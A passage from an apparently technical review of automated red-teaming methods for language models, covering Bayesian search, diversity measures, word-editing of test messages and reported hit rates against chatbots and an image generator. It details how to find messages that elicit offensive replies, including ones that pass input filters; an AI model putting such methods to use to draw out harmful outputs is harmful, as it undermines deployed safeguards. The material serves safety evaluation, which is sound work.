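(The printed formula has the signs reversed, which would make the probability negative.) With several descriptors, BOP-Elites multiplies these probabilities, which assumes that the descriptors are independent. The acquisition function then averages expected improvement over the cells in which the solution might land:

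$$\text{EJIE}(x) = \sum_r P(x \in r)\ \text{EI}_r(x).$$

$\text{EI}_r$ is the expected improvement over the highest score found in cell $r$, or over 0 if the cell is empty. The baseline of 0 suits failure scores because only a reply that scores above 0 would add anything to an empty cell.

Suppose the descriptor is how violent a reply is, from 0 to 1, and replies are divided at 0.5 into a non-violent cell and a violent one. The search has already found a non-violent failure that scored 0.8, and the violent cell is empty. The first candidate has a predicted failure score of 0.5 and a predicted violence of 0.37. The second has a predicted failure score of 0.2 and a predicted violence of 0.58. For both candidates, the standard deviation is 0.3 for the score and 0.1 for violence. The first candidate has a 90 per cent chance of landing in the non-violent cell, where it probably wouldn't beat the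 existing score of 0.8, so its value is only 0.07. The second has a 79 per cent chance of landing in the empty cell, which gives it a value of 0.19, so the program tests it first.

Some cells may be impossible to fill. A chatbot may never give a violent reply to a polite question, but the surrogate will still assign some probability to that outcome for messages near the cell's boundary. Because filling an empty cell counts as a large improvement, the search can waste many tests there. Kent and colleagues therefore ignore any cell whose probability is below a cut-off, which rises towards one half as the search learns more. In a grid of 100 cells, the cut-off starts at 0.01 and, if the predictions of cells have been accurate, reaches about 0.07 once the search has run four times its initial number of tests.

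Kent and colleagues report that BOP-Elites significantly outperformed MAP-Elites and two methods with surrogates on optimisation benchmarks. It failed in one of their cases, a grid of 2,500 cells with a budget of only 1,250 tests. Perera and colleagues say it also performs poorly on problems with more than 10 dimensions, which is a concern for text because the surrogates would have to predict each descriptor from hundreds of numbers.

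The grid allows at most one failure per cell on the final list, though some cells may stay empty. The descriptors, chosen before the first test, determine which failures count as different. If two failures differ only in a property the grid doesn't measure, they fall in the same cell, and the program drops the one with the lower score. The search can therefore lose a kind of failure that nobody anticipated, because it has no cell of its own and may share one with a familiar failure that scored higher. The number of cells also limits how many failures the search can report, and it grows quickly as descriptors are added. Three descriptors with ten ranges each make 1,000 cells.

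### Smaller rewards for repeated finds

Diverse active search also uses categories, but it keeps every find and gives less credit for each further one in the same class. For a single query, Nguyen and Garnett calculate the expected gain from testing a message $x$ as

$$\Delta(x) = \sum_c p_c(x)\left[f_c(m_c+1)-f_c(m_c)\right],$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the probability that $x$ belongs to target class $c$, $m_c$ is the number already found in that class, and $f_c$ is the reward for having found that many.

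With their default reward, $\log(1+m)$, a 51st failure about invisibility adds 0.019 and the first failure in a new class adds 0.693. A message with a 95 per cent chance of causing another invisibility failure therefore has an expected reward of 0.018, while one with a 10 per cent chance of causing a failure in a new class has an expected reward of 0.069. The search would choose the second message even if its chance were only 3 per cent. With a square-root reward, $\sqrt{m}$, the amount added by each further failure in a class falls more slowly. The expected rewards would be 0.067 and 0.100, and the second message would need a chance of at least 7 per cent to be chosen. A tester can also give classes different rewards, so that a tenth failure involving dangerous medical advice counts for more than a first mild insult.

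Like budget-aware active search, their method treats all the queries left after the next one as a single batch. Calculating the expected reward of a batch exactly is too slow, because the program would have to consider every combination of classes its members might have. Nguyen and Garnett instead apply the reward to the expected number of finds, which gives an upper bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f_c(m_c')\right] \le f_c\left(m_c + \sum_{x \in X} p_c(x)\right).$$

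Here $X$ is the batch and $m_c'$ is the number of failures found in class $c$ once the batch's results are in. For one message with an even chance of belonging to a new class, the true expected reward is 0.35 and the bound is 0.41. The program builds the batch one message at a time, which always achieves at least 63 per cent of the highest possible bound. This applies only to the imagined batch, and the hardness result rules out a comparable guarantee for the whole search.

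In the drug discovery experiments, the program searched for several types of active compound among 100,000 inactive ones, with 500 queries per run. With nine target types, the method's average log reward was 23.4, which corresponds to finding about twelve compounds of each type. An active search that treated all the types as one class scored 13.8, which corresponds to fewer than four of each type. A one-step version of the diverse search scored 19.1.

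Searching for variety reduced the total number of finds. The search that ignored types found 415 active compounds on average, and the diverse one found 269. The task with 14 types has the same figure and standard error, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error. Even so, the square-root version found 304 in the nine-type task, which is also a substantial loss. When the targets were machine learning papers from nine journals and conferences, the total fell only from 459 to 434. Targets made up 31 per cent of that collection but only about 2 per cent of the drug collection.

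A much simpler method, which cycles through the classes as it searches, did slightly better in two of the eight settings in the main comparison. It could be a sensible first choice for a red team with a short list of harms to check. Both methods require the tester to know the number of classes in advance and assume that each find belongs to only one class. For a language model, something would also have to sort every failing reply into a class during the search, and its mistakes would affect which messages the program sent next.

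### The effective number of failures

The *Vendi score* measures variety from similarities alone, so it needs neither classes nor a threshold. The tester supplies a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones. The program puts the similarities of all pairs into a matrix, calculates its eigenvalues, and divides them by their sum to get $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

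$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right).$$

The score can be read as an effective number of different items. It ranges from 1, when all $n$ items are identical, to $n$, when they have nothing in common. Two messages with a similarity of 0.9 have a score of 1.22, and two with a similarity of 0.1 have a score of 1.99.

Nguyen and Dieng (2024), in *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design*, multiply this score by the average quality of the items:

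$$\text{qVS} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(x_i)\right)\text{VS}.$$

In their version of active search, the quality $s(x)$ is 1 for a target already found and, for an untested item, the predicted chance that it is a target. The program picks the item that gives the highest total when added to the targets found so far. They found that building batches one item at a time this way worked well, though they don't prove that it comes close to the best batch.

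The score depends on proportions, so it can fall when the search finds more failures. Two completely different failures score 2, but if the search then finds 98 more copies of the first, the score falls to 1.06. The selection rule can also favour messages that will not fail, because it counts a message towards variety whether it fails or not. If the search has found 100 identical failures, adding another copy that is certain to fail leaves the quality-weighted score at 1. Adding an entirely different message with no chance of failing raises it to 1.05, because the average quality drops by only 1 per cent.

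Nguyen and Dieng include a setting $q$, called the *order*, that controls how strongly the score reacts to repetition:

$$\text{VS}_q = \exp\left(\frac{1}{1-q}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i^{\,q}\right).$$

The ordinary score is the limit as the order $q$ approaches 1, and at $q = 0$ the search just counts finds. With 99 copies of one failure and a single different one, the score is 1.06 at order 1 but 1.72 at order 0.1, so a low order gives much more credit for a rare find. The table shows how the order affected two searches, one for photoswitches (light-sensitive molecules) and one for metal alloys that can form glass. The Vendi scores are all of order 1.

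| Search | Photoswitches found | Vendi score | Alloys found | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 72.2 | 30.6 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Order 0 (ignores variety) | 167.5 | 20.8 | 186.0 | 26.4 |
| Order 0.5 | 72.0 | 39.9 | 160.4 | 120.7 |
| Order 1 | 42.5 | 34.7 | 153.7 | 134.5 |

For the alloys, the search of order 1 found 17 per cent fewer targets, but their effective number was five times as high. For the photoswitches, it found fewer targets than random choice, and order 0.5 did better on both measures. Random choice was a strong baseline there because about 36 per cent of the photoswitch candidates were targets, compared with 4 per cent of the alloys.

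Overall, Nguyen and Dieng report 70 to 170 per cent more effective discoveries than the baselines. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because it measures success with the same kind of score that the method is designed to raise. Their experiments also included clothing images and the rover and landing tasks, on which a related method was competitive with ROBOT. They concede that ROBOT is the better choice for a user who is confident about the right distance, since their score trades variety against quality and allows near-copies.

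### Choosing ten messages at once

BRT sends ten messages before it updates the surrogate, so it also has to prevent repetition within each batch. If it took the ten messages with the highest acquisition values, it could send ten versions of one question, even though the first reply might have shown that the other nine were unnecessary.

Lee and colleagues avoid this with an idea from *determinantal point processes*. These are probability models over sets, in which the probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of a matrix of similarities between its members. BRT uses the posterior covariance matrix from the Gaussian process, which describes how the uncertain scores of the messages would vary together given the results so far. For two messages with a variance of 1 each and a covariance of $c$, the determinant is

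$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & c\\ c & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1-c^2.$$

A pair with a covariance of 0.9 scores 0.19, and a pair with a covariance of 0.1 scores 0.99, so the second pair ranks much higher under the rule. A pair of exact copies scores 0.

The program first shortlists the 200 messages with the highest acquisition values and puts the top one in the batch. It then repeatedly adds the message that makes the determinant of the whole batch largest, until there are ten. This takes fewer than 2,000 determinant calculations, whereas checking every possible batch of ten from the shortlist would take about $2 \times 10^{16}$. (The formula for this step in the paper's appendix uses the symbol for the overlap penalty where it must mean the failure score.)

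Adding a message to the batch multiplies the determinant by the variance its score would still have if the scores of the messages already in the batch were known. The rule therefore picks the message whose score would remain most uncertain. The program can calculate this variance before any replies arrive.

The predicted score no longer affects selection once the shortlist is complete. A message ranked 200th can enter the batch ahead of the one ranked second if its score is more uncertain. Greater uncertainty can also outweigh similarity to messages already in the batch. Suppose the first message has a variance of 0.2. A second has the same variance and no correlation with the first, which gives a determinant of 0.04. A third has a variance of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.7 with the first, which gives 0.08. The program picks the third, although it resembles the first much more closely than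 the second does.

Nguyen and Dieng point out that a determinantal point process can account for quality by multiplying each entry of the matrix by the quality scores of its two items. Suppose a near-copy of the first message has a quality of 0.9 and a covariance of 0.9 with it. A message with a covariance of 0.1 would then be the better addition if its quality was above 0.39. BRT instead relies on the shortlist to keep out messages that are unlikely to fail. That works less well when failures are rare, because the lower part of the shortlist may contain few promising messages.

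The shortlist also limits how varied a batch can be. A shortlist of 200 messages is 0.02 per cent of a pool of a million, and if all 200 concern invisibility, the batch will be ten dissimilar questions about invisibility.

The batch rule does very little to keep failures from different rounds apart. Earlier tests reduce the variance of similar messages, which makes those messages somewhat less likely to enter a batch, but the rule still allows one question about invisibility in every batch. Even if each batch were varied, a full run of 1,995 rounds could spend a tenth of its budget on such questions. BRT relies on the adaptive overlap penalty to prevent this.

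## Editing inputs and generating new ones

A search that only selects messages from a pool cannot find a failure that no message in the pool triggers. Agarwal and colleagues split the shortfall of a search into two parts. Let $f^{\star}$ be the highest score any text can get, $F^{\star}$ the highest average score available in the space the program searches, and $F$ the average score at the point it chooses. Then

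$$f^{\star}-F = \left(f^{\star}-F^{\star}\right)+\left(F^{\star}-F\right).$$

More queries or a better acquisition function can reduce only the second part. Reducing the first requires a different space, usually a larger one.

### Edits of up to three words

BRT(e) extends the search space to every text made by replacing up to three words in a pool message. If a message has 20 words and each has 40 possible replacements, there are 800 versions with one word changed, 304,000 with two and about 73 million with three. A pool of a million such messages would have more than 70 trillion edited versions.

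The replacements come from RoBERTa-large, a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it. Lee and colleagues hide one word at a time and keep up to 40 of the most probable predictions that are the same part of speech as the original. If a message has more than 20 words, the program picks 20 at random in each step and can replace only those.

In each round, the program selects ten messages from the pool and edits each one separately. It ranks every version of the message with one word replaced, keeps the best, and repeats this twice from the version it kept. Over these three steps, the program ranks up to 2,400 versions of each message but sends only the final one to the target model. If the target model had to answer every version, a budget of 20,000 queries would cover about eight messages.

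The ranking still takes computing time, because BRT(e) may have to embed 24,000 new texts per round, or about 48 million in a full run, whereas BRT(s) embeds each pool message once. On the ConvAI2 pool, BRT(e) took 13 hours, compared with three for BRT(s). The step-by-step search can also miss two replacements that raise the score only in combination, because it discards the first if that replacement looks unpromising by itself.

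### The selector and the editor

BRT(e) uses two Gaussian processes because it has to choose a message and then an edit. The *selector* predicts the best score that editing a pool message $t$ can reach,

$$\max_{u\in B_3(t)} f(u),$$

where $B_3(t)$ contains every text within three word replacements of $t$. The *editor* predicts $f(u)$ for one particular text $u$.

After each query, the program records the original message, the edited text and the score. It fits the selector to the original messages and the editor to the edited texts, using the same scores for both. For example, suppose the earlier question about a desert island scores 0.6 with "grab" in place of "bring". The program adds 0.6 to the selector's data as a score reachable by editing the original question, and to the editor's data as the score of the new wording. The original question's own score remains unknown because the program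 never sends that version.

A single surrogate fitted to the edited texts could predict the score of an unedited pool message. Selecting messages by this prediction would favour those that already fail and miss harmless ones that a single replacement would turn into failures. Finding these would require ranking the edits of every pool message, up to 2.4 billion texts per round for a pool of a million messages. A surrogate fitted only to the original messages would avoid this work, but its data would not include which edits had succeeded.

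The selector's data tend to understate what editing can achieve. Each score is for the one edit that the program sent, and a better edit may exist. The first 50 inputs are not edited, so their scores may be well below what editing could reach. The printed algorithm also excludes only texts it has already sent, which after the first round are the edited versions. It can therefore select an original message again in a later batch, and a successful edit makes this more likely. The overlap penalty counteracts this, because the original shares most of its words with the recorded failure.

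However, the editor can also reduce the penalty just by changing words. For example, an exact copy of a known nine-word failure has a BLEU score of 1. If the editor replaces three non-adjacent words in the middle with words that no earlier failure contains, six of the nine words and two of the eight pairs of adjacent words still match, so the score falls to √(6/9 × 2/8) ≈ 0.41. With a penalty weight of 0.3, the text's priority rises by 0.18, although the chatbot may be failing for the same reason. Low word overlap is therefore weaker evidence of different failure modes when a program has edited the texts.

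### Meaning and fluency

A masked language model suggests words that fit the sentence, whether or not they preserve its meaning. In one edit that Lee and colleagues list, the user originally names a favourite colour and asks if the chatbot is married. The edited message names someone else's favourite colour and asks if the chatbot agrees. This change would spoil an attack on a text classifier, because the correct label might change too. BRT scores the new reply on its own, so the edited message is a valid test input. But comparing the two replies reveals little about whether the chatbot is sensitive to small changes in wording, because the user has asked a different question.

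Edits can also produce odd sentences even when every replacement is the right part of speech, as in "What would you do if we have a superpower to turn back today?" A developer may reasonably give less weight to a failure that depends on a sentence few users would write.

Perplexity offers a rough automatic check. For a message of $m$ tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model reads), it is

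$$\text{PPL}(u)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p\left(w_j\mid w_1,\dots,w_{j-1}\right)\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the earlier ones. In a message with a perplexity of 94, the average that the fluency term achieved in the earlier experiment, the geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/94. (The printed formula for that term has a sign that would reward high perplexity, so a tester should subtract a penalty that grows with it.)

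That experiment used BRT(s), which chooses among existing messages, so it does not show how well the term would restrain the editor. If an edit replaces a word of probability 1/50 with one of probability 1/5,000, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity of a ten-token message rises by 58 per cent. The perplexity of a 40-token message rises by only 12 per cent. At the weight used in the experiment, even a 58 per cent rise from a perplexity of 94 would lower the priority by only about 0.002, which would rarely affect which edit the program chooses. A larger weight would have more effect, but it would also steer the search away from the typing errors and fragments that real users write.

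### New inputs from a language model

A generator, meaning a language model that writes test inputs, can produce messages unlike anything in the pool. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, use a Gaussian process to choose the examples that the generator sees. Their program gives each pool input the priority

$$\alpha(x)=\mathbb{1}\left[\mu(x)+\beta s(x)\ge h\right]s^2(x),$$

where $h$ is the failure threshold and the bracketed condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. With $\beta=0$, the rule keeps inputs with at least an even chance of failing and picks the most uncertain of them. Among the earlier candidates A, B and C, it would reject C and prefer B to A. The generator then receives the chosen inputs, with instructions to work out what they have in common and write a harder case.

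The new cases tend to copy the subject of the examples, so problems about counting apples lead to more of the same. ProEval therefore chooses a topic separately, using the UCB1 rule, which scores each topic by its failure rate plus a bonus. In its standard form, the bonus is $\sqrt{2\ln n/n_s}$ after $n$ tests in total and $n_s$ on the topic. After 100 tests, a topic with 12 failures in 20 tests scores 0.60 + 0.68 = 1.28, and one with a single failure in four tests scores 0.25 + 1.52 = 1.77. The program picks the second topic and prompts the generator to apply the failure pattern to it.

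ProEval uses the surrogate to help choose the examples, but sends the new text to the target model without first predicting its score. A tester could have the generator write 20 texts and send only the one with the highest predicted score. For example, if the scores of generated texts followed a normal distribution with a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 12 per cent would fail. Filtering would raise the failure rate to about 38 per cent if predictions had a correlation of 0.5 with the true scores, but only to about 15 per cent if the correlation were 0.1.

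Predictions for newly written text are likely to be fairly weak. When Huang, Zeng and colleagues estimated the failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, their method did better on all nine benchmarks with other models' results on the same questions than with unadapted text embeddings. A newly generated question has no such results. A tester could run a cheaper model on it first, but this works only if the cheaper model is good enough. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used small language models to choose which questions to score when estimating a larger model's error. This generally worked well for weaker configurations of the larger models, but gave little or no advantage over uniform sampling for stronger ones.

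*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) combined a language model with Gaussian processes to test image recognition systems. The language model chose scenarios from fixed categories such as weather and season, and the Gaussian processes overrode its choice in about a tenth of the steps. On an aircraft detector with 1,440 possible scenarios, this method found many more failures than letting the language model choose when to consult the Gaussian processes. Martin and colleagues suggest that the language model chose inconsistently and sometimes repeated inputs. They also fitted a separate Gaussian process to each category, which makes it hard to represent a failure that occurs only when, say, snow and twilight coincide.

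A generator can produce variety without a surrogate. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had GPT-4o propose 5,000 sets of related tasks, compare each with its nearest neighbours in embedding space, and keep the 1,330 it judged interestingly new. About a fifth of its proposals still passed this filter at the end of the run. The program tested every set it kept, without predicting which ones the target model would fail.

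Some generated tests are faulty. People who reviewed tasks from that experiment judged 92.2 per cent of them clear and valid. Afkanpour and colleagues checked 180 generated mathematics problems by hand. Their automatic verifier had accepted 159 solutions, of which one was wrong, and rejected 21, of which 14 were right. When an accepted solution is wrong, a correct answer to the problem will usually be scored as a failure. If a model truly fails 2 per cent of problems, an error rate of one in 159 would make roughly a quarter of its recorded failures spurious. A search for failures could increase this share by seeking out problems similar to the faulty ones.

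### Whole conversations

Filtering candidates before running them saves more when each test is a conversation. In *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark in which a language model plays the user, a typical scenario takes about nine calls to the target model and 17 to the simulator. A generator could write 20 short scenario descriptions in fewer calls, and the surrogate could choose one to run.

The surrogate can make useful predictions only if the embedding of a scenario represents both what the user reveals and the order in which they reveal it. When *TurnFlow* merges all the turns into one message as a check, some consistent failures become consistent passes. An embedding of the facts alone would put both versions in nearly the same place, so the surrogate would predict similar scores for them. The embedding also needs to reflect the user's goal, any change of mind, and what the target model can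 do with its tools. A tester could add some of these as separate numbers with their own length scales, as BRT does with the input score.

It's easy to overestimate how well an embedding captures the similarity between scenarios. Afkanpour and colleagues found that mathematical skills from the same area had similar embeddings, but the text they embedded included the area's name. It is more useful to check whether scenarios with similar embeddings receive similar failure scores.

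The description also leaves much of the conversation undecided, because the simulated user responds to what the target model says. A transcript would contain more information. Huang, Zeng and colleagues estimated failure rates more accurately on six of seven benchmarks when they combined embeddings of the question and the target model's reasoning, although one of the gains was tiny. But the reasoning, like a transcript, exists only after the target model has run, so using it can reduce the amount of scoring but not the number of queries. *DreamTest* (2026) instead simulates how a test will unfold before running it. It predicted failures better than the other methods on three control tasks, but it learned from the tested agent's own training records, which an outside tester of a language model would rarely have.

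Other recent methods run every conversation they consider. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a language model to propose new instructions for the simulated user, then compares the instructions by running the conversations and penalising invalid ones. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), giving the simulated user a set of strategies raised the failure rate from 19.2 to 82.7 per cent. The guided simulator completed only about half as many valid conversations in the same time, so it found roughly 2.2 times as many failures in total. It also covered slightly fewer clusters of failures than the unguided simulator (96.9 per cent against 99.0).

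Simulated users can be unnatural in ways that a fluency score would miss. An automatic checker in *ToolTurns* (2026) flagged 42.7 per cent of 1,272 simulated user turns for defects such as repeating earlier requests or ignoring the context. Rewriting the flagged turns removed 41 per cent of the defects, and human judges preferred the new version in 76 of 120 pairs. The checker flagged templated phrasing most often, but fixing it made no clear difference to the judges.

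## How many more failures the search finds

In 2023 Lee and colleagues tested BRT on five chatbots, GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. The results are better evidence about the search method than about how often language models fail today. Each run was limited to 20,000 queries for BlenderBot-3B, GODEL-large and DialoGPT-large, 10,000 for GPT-3, and 5,000 for the two GPT-3.5 chatbots and the image generator. Most figures are averages of three runs. Those for the GPT-3.5 chatbots have no standard deviations and may come from single runs.

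### Hit rates against BlenderBot-3B

Two of the baselines choose messages from the pool: one picks them at random, and the other picks the most offensive ones by input score. The other two baselines write new messages. Few-shot generation shows a language model five messages from the pool and has it continue the list. The five are drawn with probability proportional to $e^{10f}$, where $f$ is the failure score, so a message that scored 0.4 is about 400 times as likely to be drawn as one that scored −0.2. Fine-tuned generation trains a small language model, OPT-1.3B, on 90 per cent of the failure cases in the pool and then uses it to generate messages.

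The table gives hit rates in per cent for 20,000 queries. Lee and colleagues ran few-shot generation with two language models, and the table shows the better result for each pool.

| Method | Bloom | OPT-66B | ConvAI2 | Empathetic Dialogues | Bot Adversarial Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.8 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 25.2 |
| BRT(s) | 10.3 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 50.2 |
| Sorting by input score | 7.8 | 41.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 57.2 |
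| BRT(s+r) | 12.4 | 52.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 57.5 |
| Few-shot generation | 7.4 | 33.4 | 13.1 | 13.9 | 30.2 |
| Fine-tuned generation | 12.0 | 41.9 | 16.4 | 13.7 | 52.6 |
| BRT(e) | 39.1 | 70.8 | 44.0 | 41.3 | 65.2 |
| BRT(e+r) | 41.2 | 72.3 | 45.0 | 40.2 | 66.4 |

On the Bloom pool, BRT(s) found about 2,060 failure cases, while random choice found 160. Finding 2,060 at random would take more than 250,000 queries. BRT(e) found about 7,800 failure cases, over three times as many as the best generation baseline.

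BRT(e) beat every baseline on all five pools. BRT(s), which doesn't use editing, did worse than sorting on three of the pools, and both generation baselines beat it on three.

The pattern was similar for GODEL-large. On the Bloom pool, random choice had a hit rate of 1.8 per cent, BRT(s) 17.9 and BRT(e) 36.8. BRT(e) trailed only on the Bot Adversarial Dialogue pool, where it reached 51.5 per cent and fine-tuned generation 53.5. The generated failures were much more repetitive, though, with an overlap of 59.4 compared with 42.4 for BRT(e). On the DailyDialog pool, BRT(e) had hit rates of 37.9 per cent against BlenderBot-3B and 24.8 against DialoGPT-large. The best baseline, fine-tuned generation, reached 20.6 and 13.1.

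### GPT-3.5 chatbots and other targets

Lee and colleagues tested the two GPT-3.5 chatbots, Marv and Friend chat, with messages from the Bot Adversarial Dialogue pool. Marv was a sarcastic character that OpenAI offered as an example for developers.

| Method | Marv | Friend chat |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35.5% | 10.7% |
| BRT(s) | 76.3% | 40.4% |
| Sorting by input score | 85.4% | 40.8% |
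| BRT(s+r) | 88.1% | 52.5% |
| Few-shot generation | 47.2% | 23.0% |
| Fine-tuned generation | 57.4% | 30.5% |
| BRT(e) | 82.8% | 64.2% |

Just sorting the pool beat both BRT(s) and BRT(e) on Marv, probably because a sarcastic chatbot often answers an offensive message with an offensive reply. Editing helped considerably on Friend chat, which failed less than a third as often as Marv on random messages.

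With Stable Diffusion as the target, BRT(s) raised the hit rate from 5.5 to 27.6 per cent, and BRT(e) reached 71.3 per cent. Fine-tuned generation reached 47.9 per cent and few-shot generation 6.5 per cent. The gains were smaller for GPT-3. When the scorer measured profanity, the hit rate was 24.1 per cent for random openings, 40.4 per cent for BRT(s) and 46.8 per cent for BRT(s+r). Lee and colleagues did not test editing on GPT-3.

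### Inoffensive messages only

A company could block many offensive messages with an input filter. Lee and colleagues repeated part of the experiment after removing from the pool all the messages that their classifier marked as offensive. They also stopped the generation methods from sending offensive messages. They class BRT(e) as a generation method, so its edited messages presumably had to pass the same check.

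| Method | Bloom, filtered | ConvAI2, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Sorting by input score | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| BRT(s+r) | 6.4% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned generation | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| BRT(e+r) | 15.6% | 21.2% |

These figures are for BlenderBot-3B. BRT(e+r)'s hit rates were less than half those on the full pools, so many of the failures it found there probably involved offensive messages. Its advantage over fine-tuned generation fell only from 3.4 to 2.9 times on Bloom and stayed at 2.7 times on ConvAI2. The remaining failures are arguably more useful to a developer, since a filter on user messages would not prevent them.

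The same test on GODEL-large gave BRT(e+r) hit rates of 16.3 and 16.9 per cent, but the first had a standard deviation of 4.5 points over the three runs. The GODEL-large baselines are also doubtful. For both generation methods, their hit rates, overlaps and standard deviations are exactly the same as those the paper prints for BlenderBot-3B. Two different chatbots are very unlikely to give identical results, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

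### How many failures a pool contains

The hit rate of random choice can be used to estimate how many failures a pool contains, and therefore the highest hit rate that selection alone can reach. The next table extends the earlier ConvAI2 estimate to all five pools, with BlenderBot-3B as the target and 20,000 queries.

| Candidate pool | Share of pool tested | Estimated failures in pool | Highest possible hit rate | Share of failures found by BRT(s) | Share found by BRT(s+r) |
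|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 2% | 8,000 | 40% | 26% | 31% |
| OPT-66B | 4% | 21,000 | 100% | 11% | 50% |
| ConvAI2 | 17% | 1,280 | 6.4% | 67% | 75% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 32% | 1,760 | 8.8% | 79% | 82% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 32% | 15,900 | 79% | 63% | 72% |

BRT(s) had a lower hit rate on Empathetic Dialogues (7.0 per cent) than on Bloom (10.3 per cent), but it found about four-fifths of all the failures in the Empathetic Dialogues pool. Testing a random 32 per cent of that pool, the share BRT(s) tested, would on average find 32 per cent of the failures, so no selection method could find more than about 3.2 times as many as random choice. BRT(s) found 2.5 times as many. On the Bloom pool, where the limit is 50 times, it found 13 times as many.

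By editing messages, BRT(e) reached a hit rate of 44.0 per cent on the ConvAI2 pool, or 8,800 failures, about seven times as many as the whole pool contains. At least 7,500 of these must have been messages that BRT(s) could not send. Even a perfect selector would have reached only 6.4 per cent, so the rise from 4.3 to 44.0 per cent comes mainly from the larger search space.

Editing helped more on the pools where failures were scarcer. With the input score in use, it multiplied the hit rate by 9.4 on ConvAI2, 5.6 on Empathetic Dialogues and 3.3 on Bloom, but by only 1.4 on OPT-66B and 1.2 on Bot Adversarial Dialogue, the two pools with plenty of failures. A tester with a large, failure-rich pool may therefore get most of the benefit without editing. None of the reported experiments replaced words at random for comparison, so they don't show how much the editor's surrogate contributes.

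### When sorting is enough

Sorting by input score doesn't use a surrogate or earlier results, but with BlenderBot-3B it came within one percentage point of BRT(s+r) on all four pools of human dialogue. The two methods tied at 4.8 per cent on ConvAI2, and they scored 57.2 and 57.5 per cent on Bot Adversarial Dialogue. The surrogate made a clear difference on the two pools written by language models, Bloom and OPT-66B.

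The size of the budget relative to the pool may explain this. Sorting found between 72 and 78 per cent of the failures on the human pools, which left little room for improvement, but only about 20 per cent on Bloom and 40 per cent on OPT-66B. The Friend chat result also fits. Sorting found roughly 30 per cent of the failures in that test, which also used the Bot Adversarial Dialogue pool but with 5,000 queries instead of 20,000. The surrogate raised the hit rate from 40.8 to 52.5 per cent.

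Sorting did worse than random choice on GPT-3, where the most profane openings had a hit rate of 19.4 per cent. Before deciding whether to use a surrogate, a tester can check for this by sending only a few hundred of the highest-scoring messages and a few hundred random ones, then comparing the hit rates.

### Queries that the hit rates leave out

The generation baselines used far more queries than their budgets suggest. Both need failure scores for messages in the pool before they can generate anything, and Lee and colleagues supplied them for every message. On the Bloom pool, this takes a million calls to the target model in addition to the 20,000 that count towards the hit rate, whereas BRT(e) made 20,000 calls in total.

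The hit rates leave out the failures that those extra calls find. For fine-tuned generation on ConvAI2, adding the 1,280 failures in the pool to the 3,280 from generated messages gives 4,560 failures in 136,000 calls, or 3.4 per cent. The same calculation on Bloom gives 1.0 per cent, barely above random choice. BRT's advantage is much larger by this measure than in the published tables.

However, a tester with 20,000 calls would use the generators differently. On the Bot Adversarial Dialogue pool, 1,000 random messages would supply about 250 failures to use as examples, leaving 19,000 calls for new messages. On Bloom they would supply only about eight, enough for a few-shot prompt but very few for fine-tuning. The generators could also learn from the replies to their own messages, as BRT does after every batch, but they did not in these experiments. The paper has no comparison in which every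 method uses the same total number of calls.

On ConvAI2, BRT(s) ran for three hours and BRT(e) for 13, as noted earlier, which works out at about 290 and 680 failures per hour respectively. BRT(e) is therefore slower per query but faster per failure, at least on a pool with so few failures to select. All the runs on dialogue pools finished within a day.

### Lower overlap by design

BRT's failures usually had less word overlap than the baselines' failures, partly because Lee and colleagues set a limit on BRT's overlap. For BRT(s) and BRT(s+r), the limit was just below the overlap of the corresponding selection baselines. For BRT(e) and BRT(e+r), it was 0.1 below the lowest overlap of any baseline. On the image task, the limit was 53, while randomly chosen failures had an overlap of 53.1.

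A search with such a limit will finish below its baseline if the controller works. BRT could meet the limit and still have a high hit rate, which is the useful finding. On the Bloom pool, for example, BRT(e) finished with an overlap of 48.6, under its limit of 49.5. Fine-tuned generation had no limit, and its overlap of 58.9 might have been lower with one.

BRT(e) appears to have exceeded its overlap limit against Friend chat. The stated rule gives a limit of 39.4, but the final overlap was 41.4, slightly higher than the 40.2 for randomly chosen failures. BRT(e) had only 5,000 queries in that run, and its penalty weight starts low and rises slowly, so the run may have ended before the weight was high enough to bring the overlap within the limit.

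This way of choosing a limit is also impractical outside an experiment, because a tester would first have to use queries to find failures with other methods and measure how much they overlap. A small random sample could give a rough figure when failures are common. On a pool like Bloom, finding 100 failures at random would take about 12,500 queries, so the tester would have to choose the limit by judgement.

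### Tests on newer models

The later studies discussed here did not compare their methods directly with BRT. The closest test of the same idea comes from Huang, Zeng and colleagues, whose ProEval system also uses a Gaussian process to choose from a fixed pool. They used it to find questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered wrongly, testing 100 questions per run. One pool came from StrategyQA, which contains yes-or-no questions that require unstated reasoning steps, and the other from GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems.

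| Method | StrategyQA: hit rate | StrategyQA: diversity | GSM8K: hit rate | GSM8K: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| ProEval, fixed embeddings | 48.0% | 0.54 | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| ProEval, tuned embeddings | 46.0% | 0.51 | 28.0% | 0.58 |

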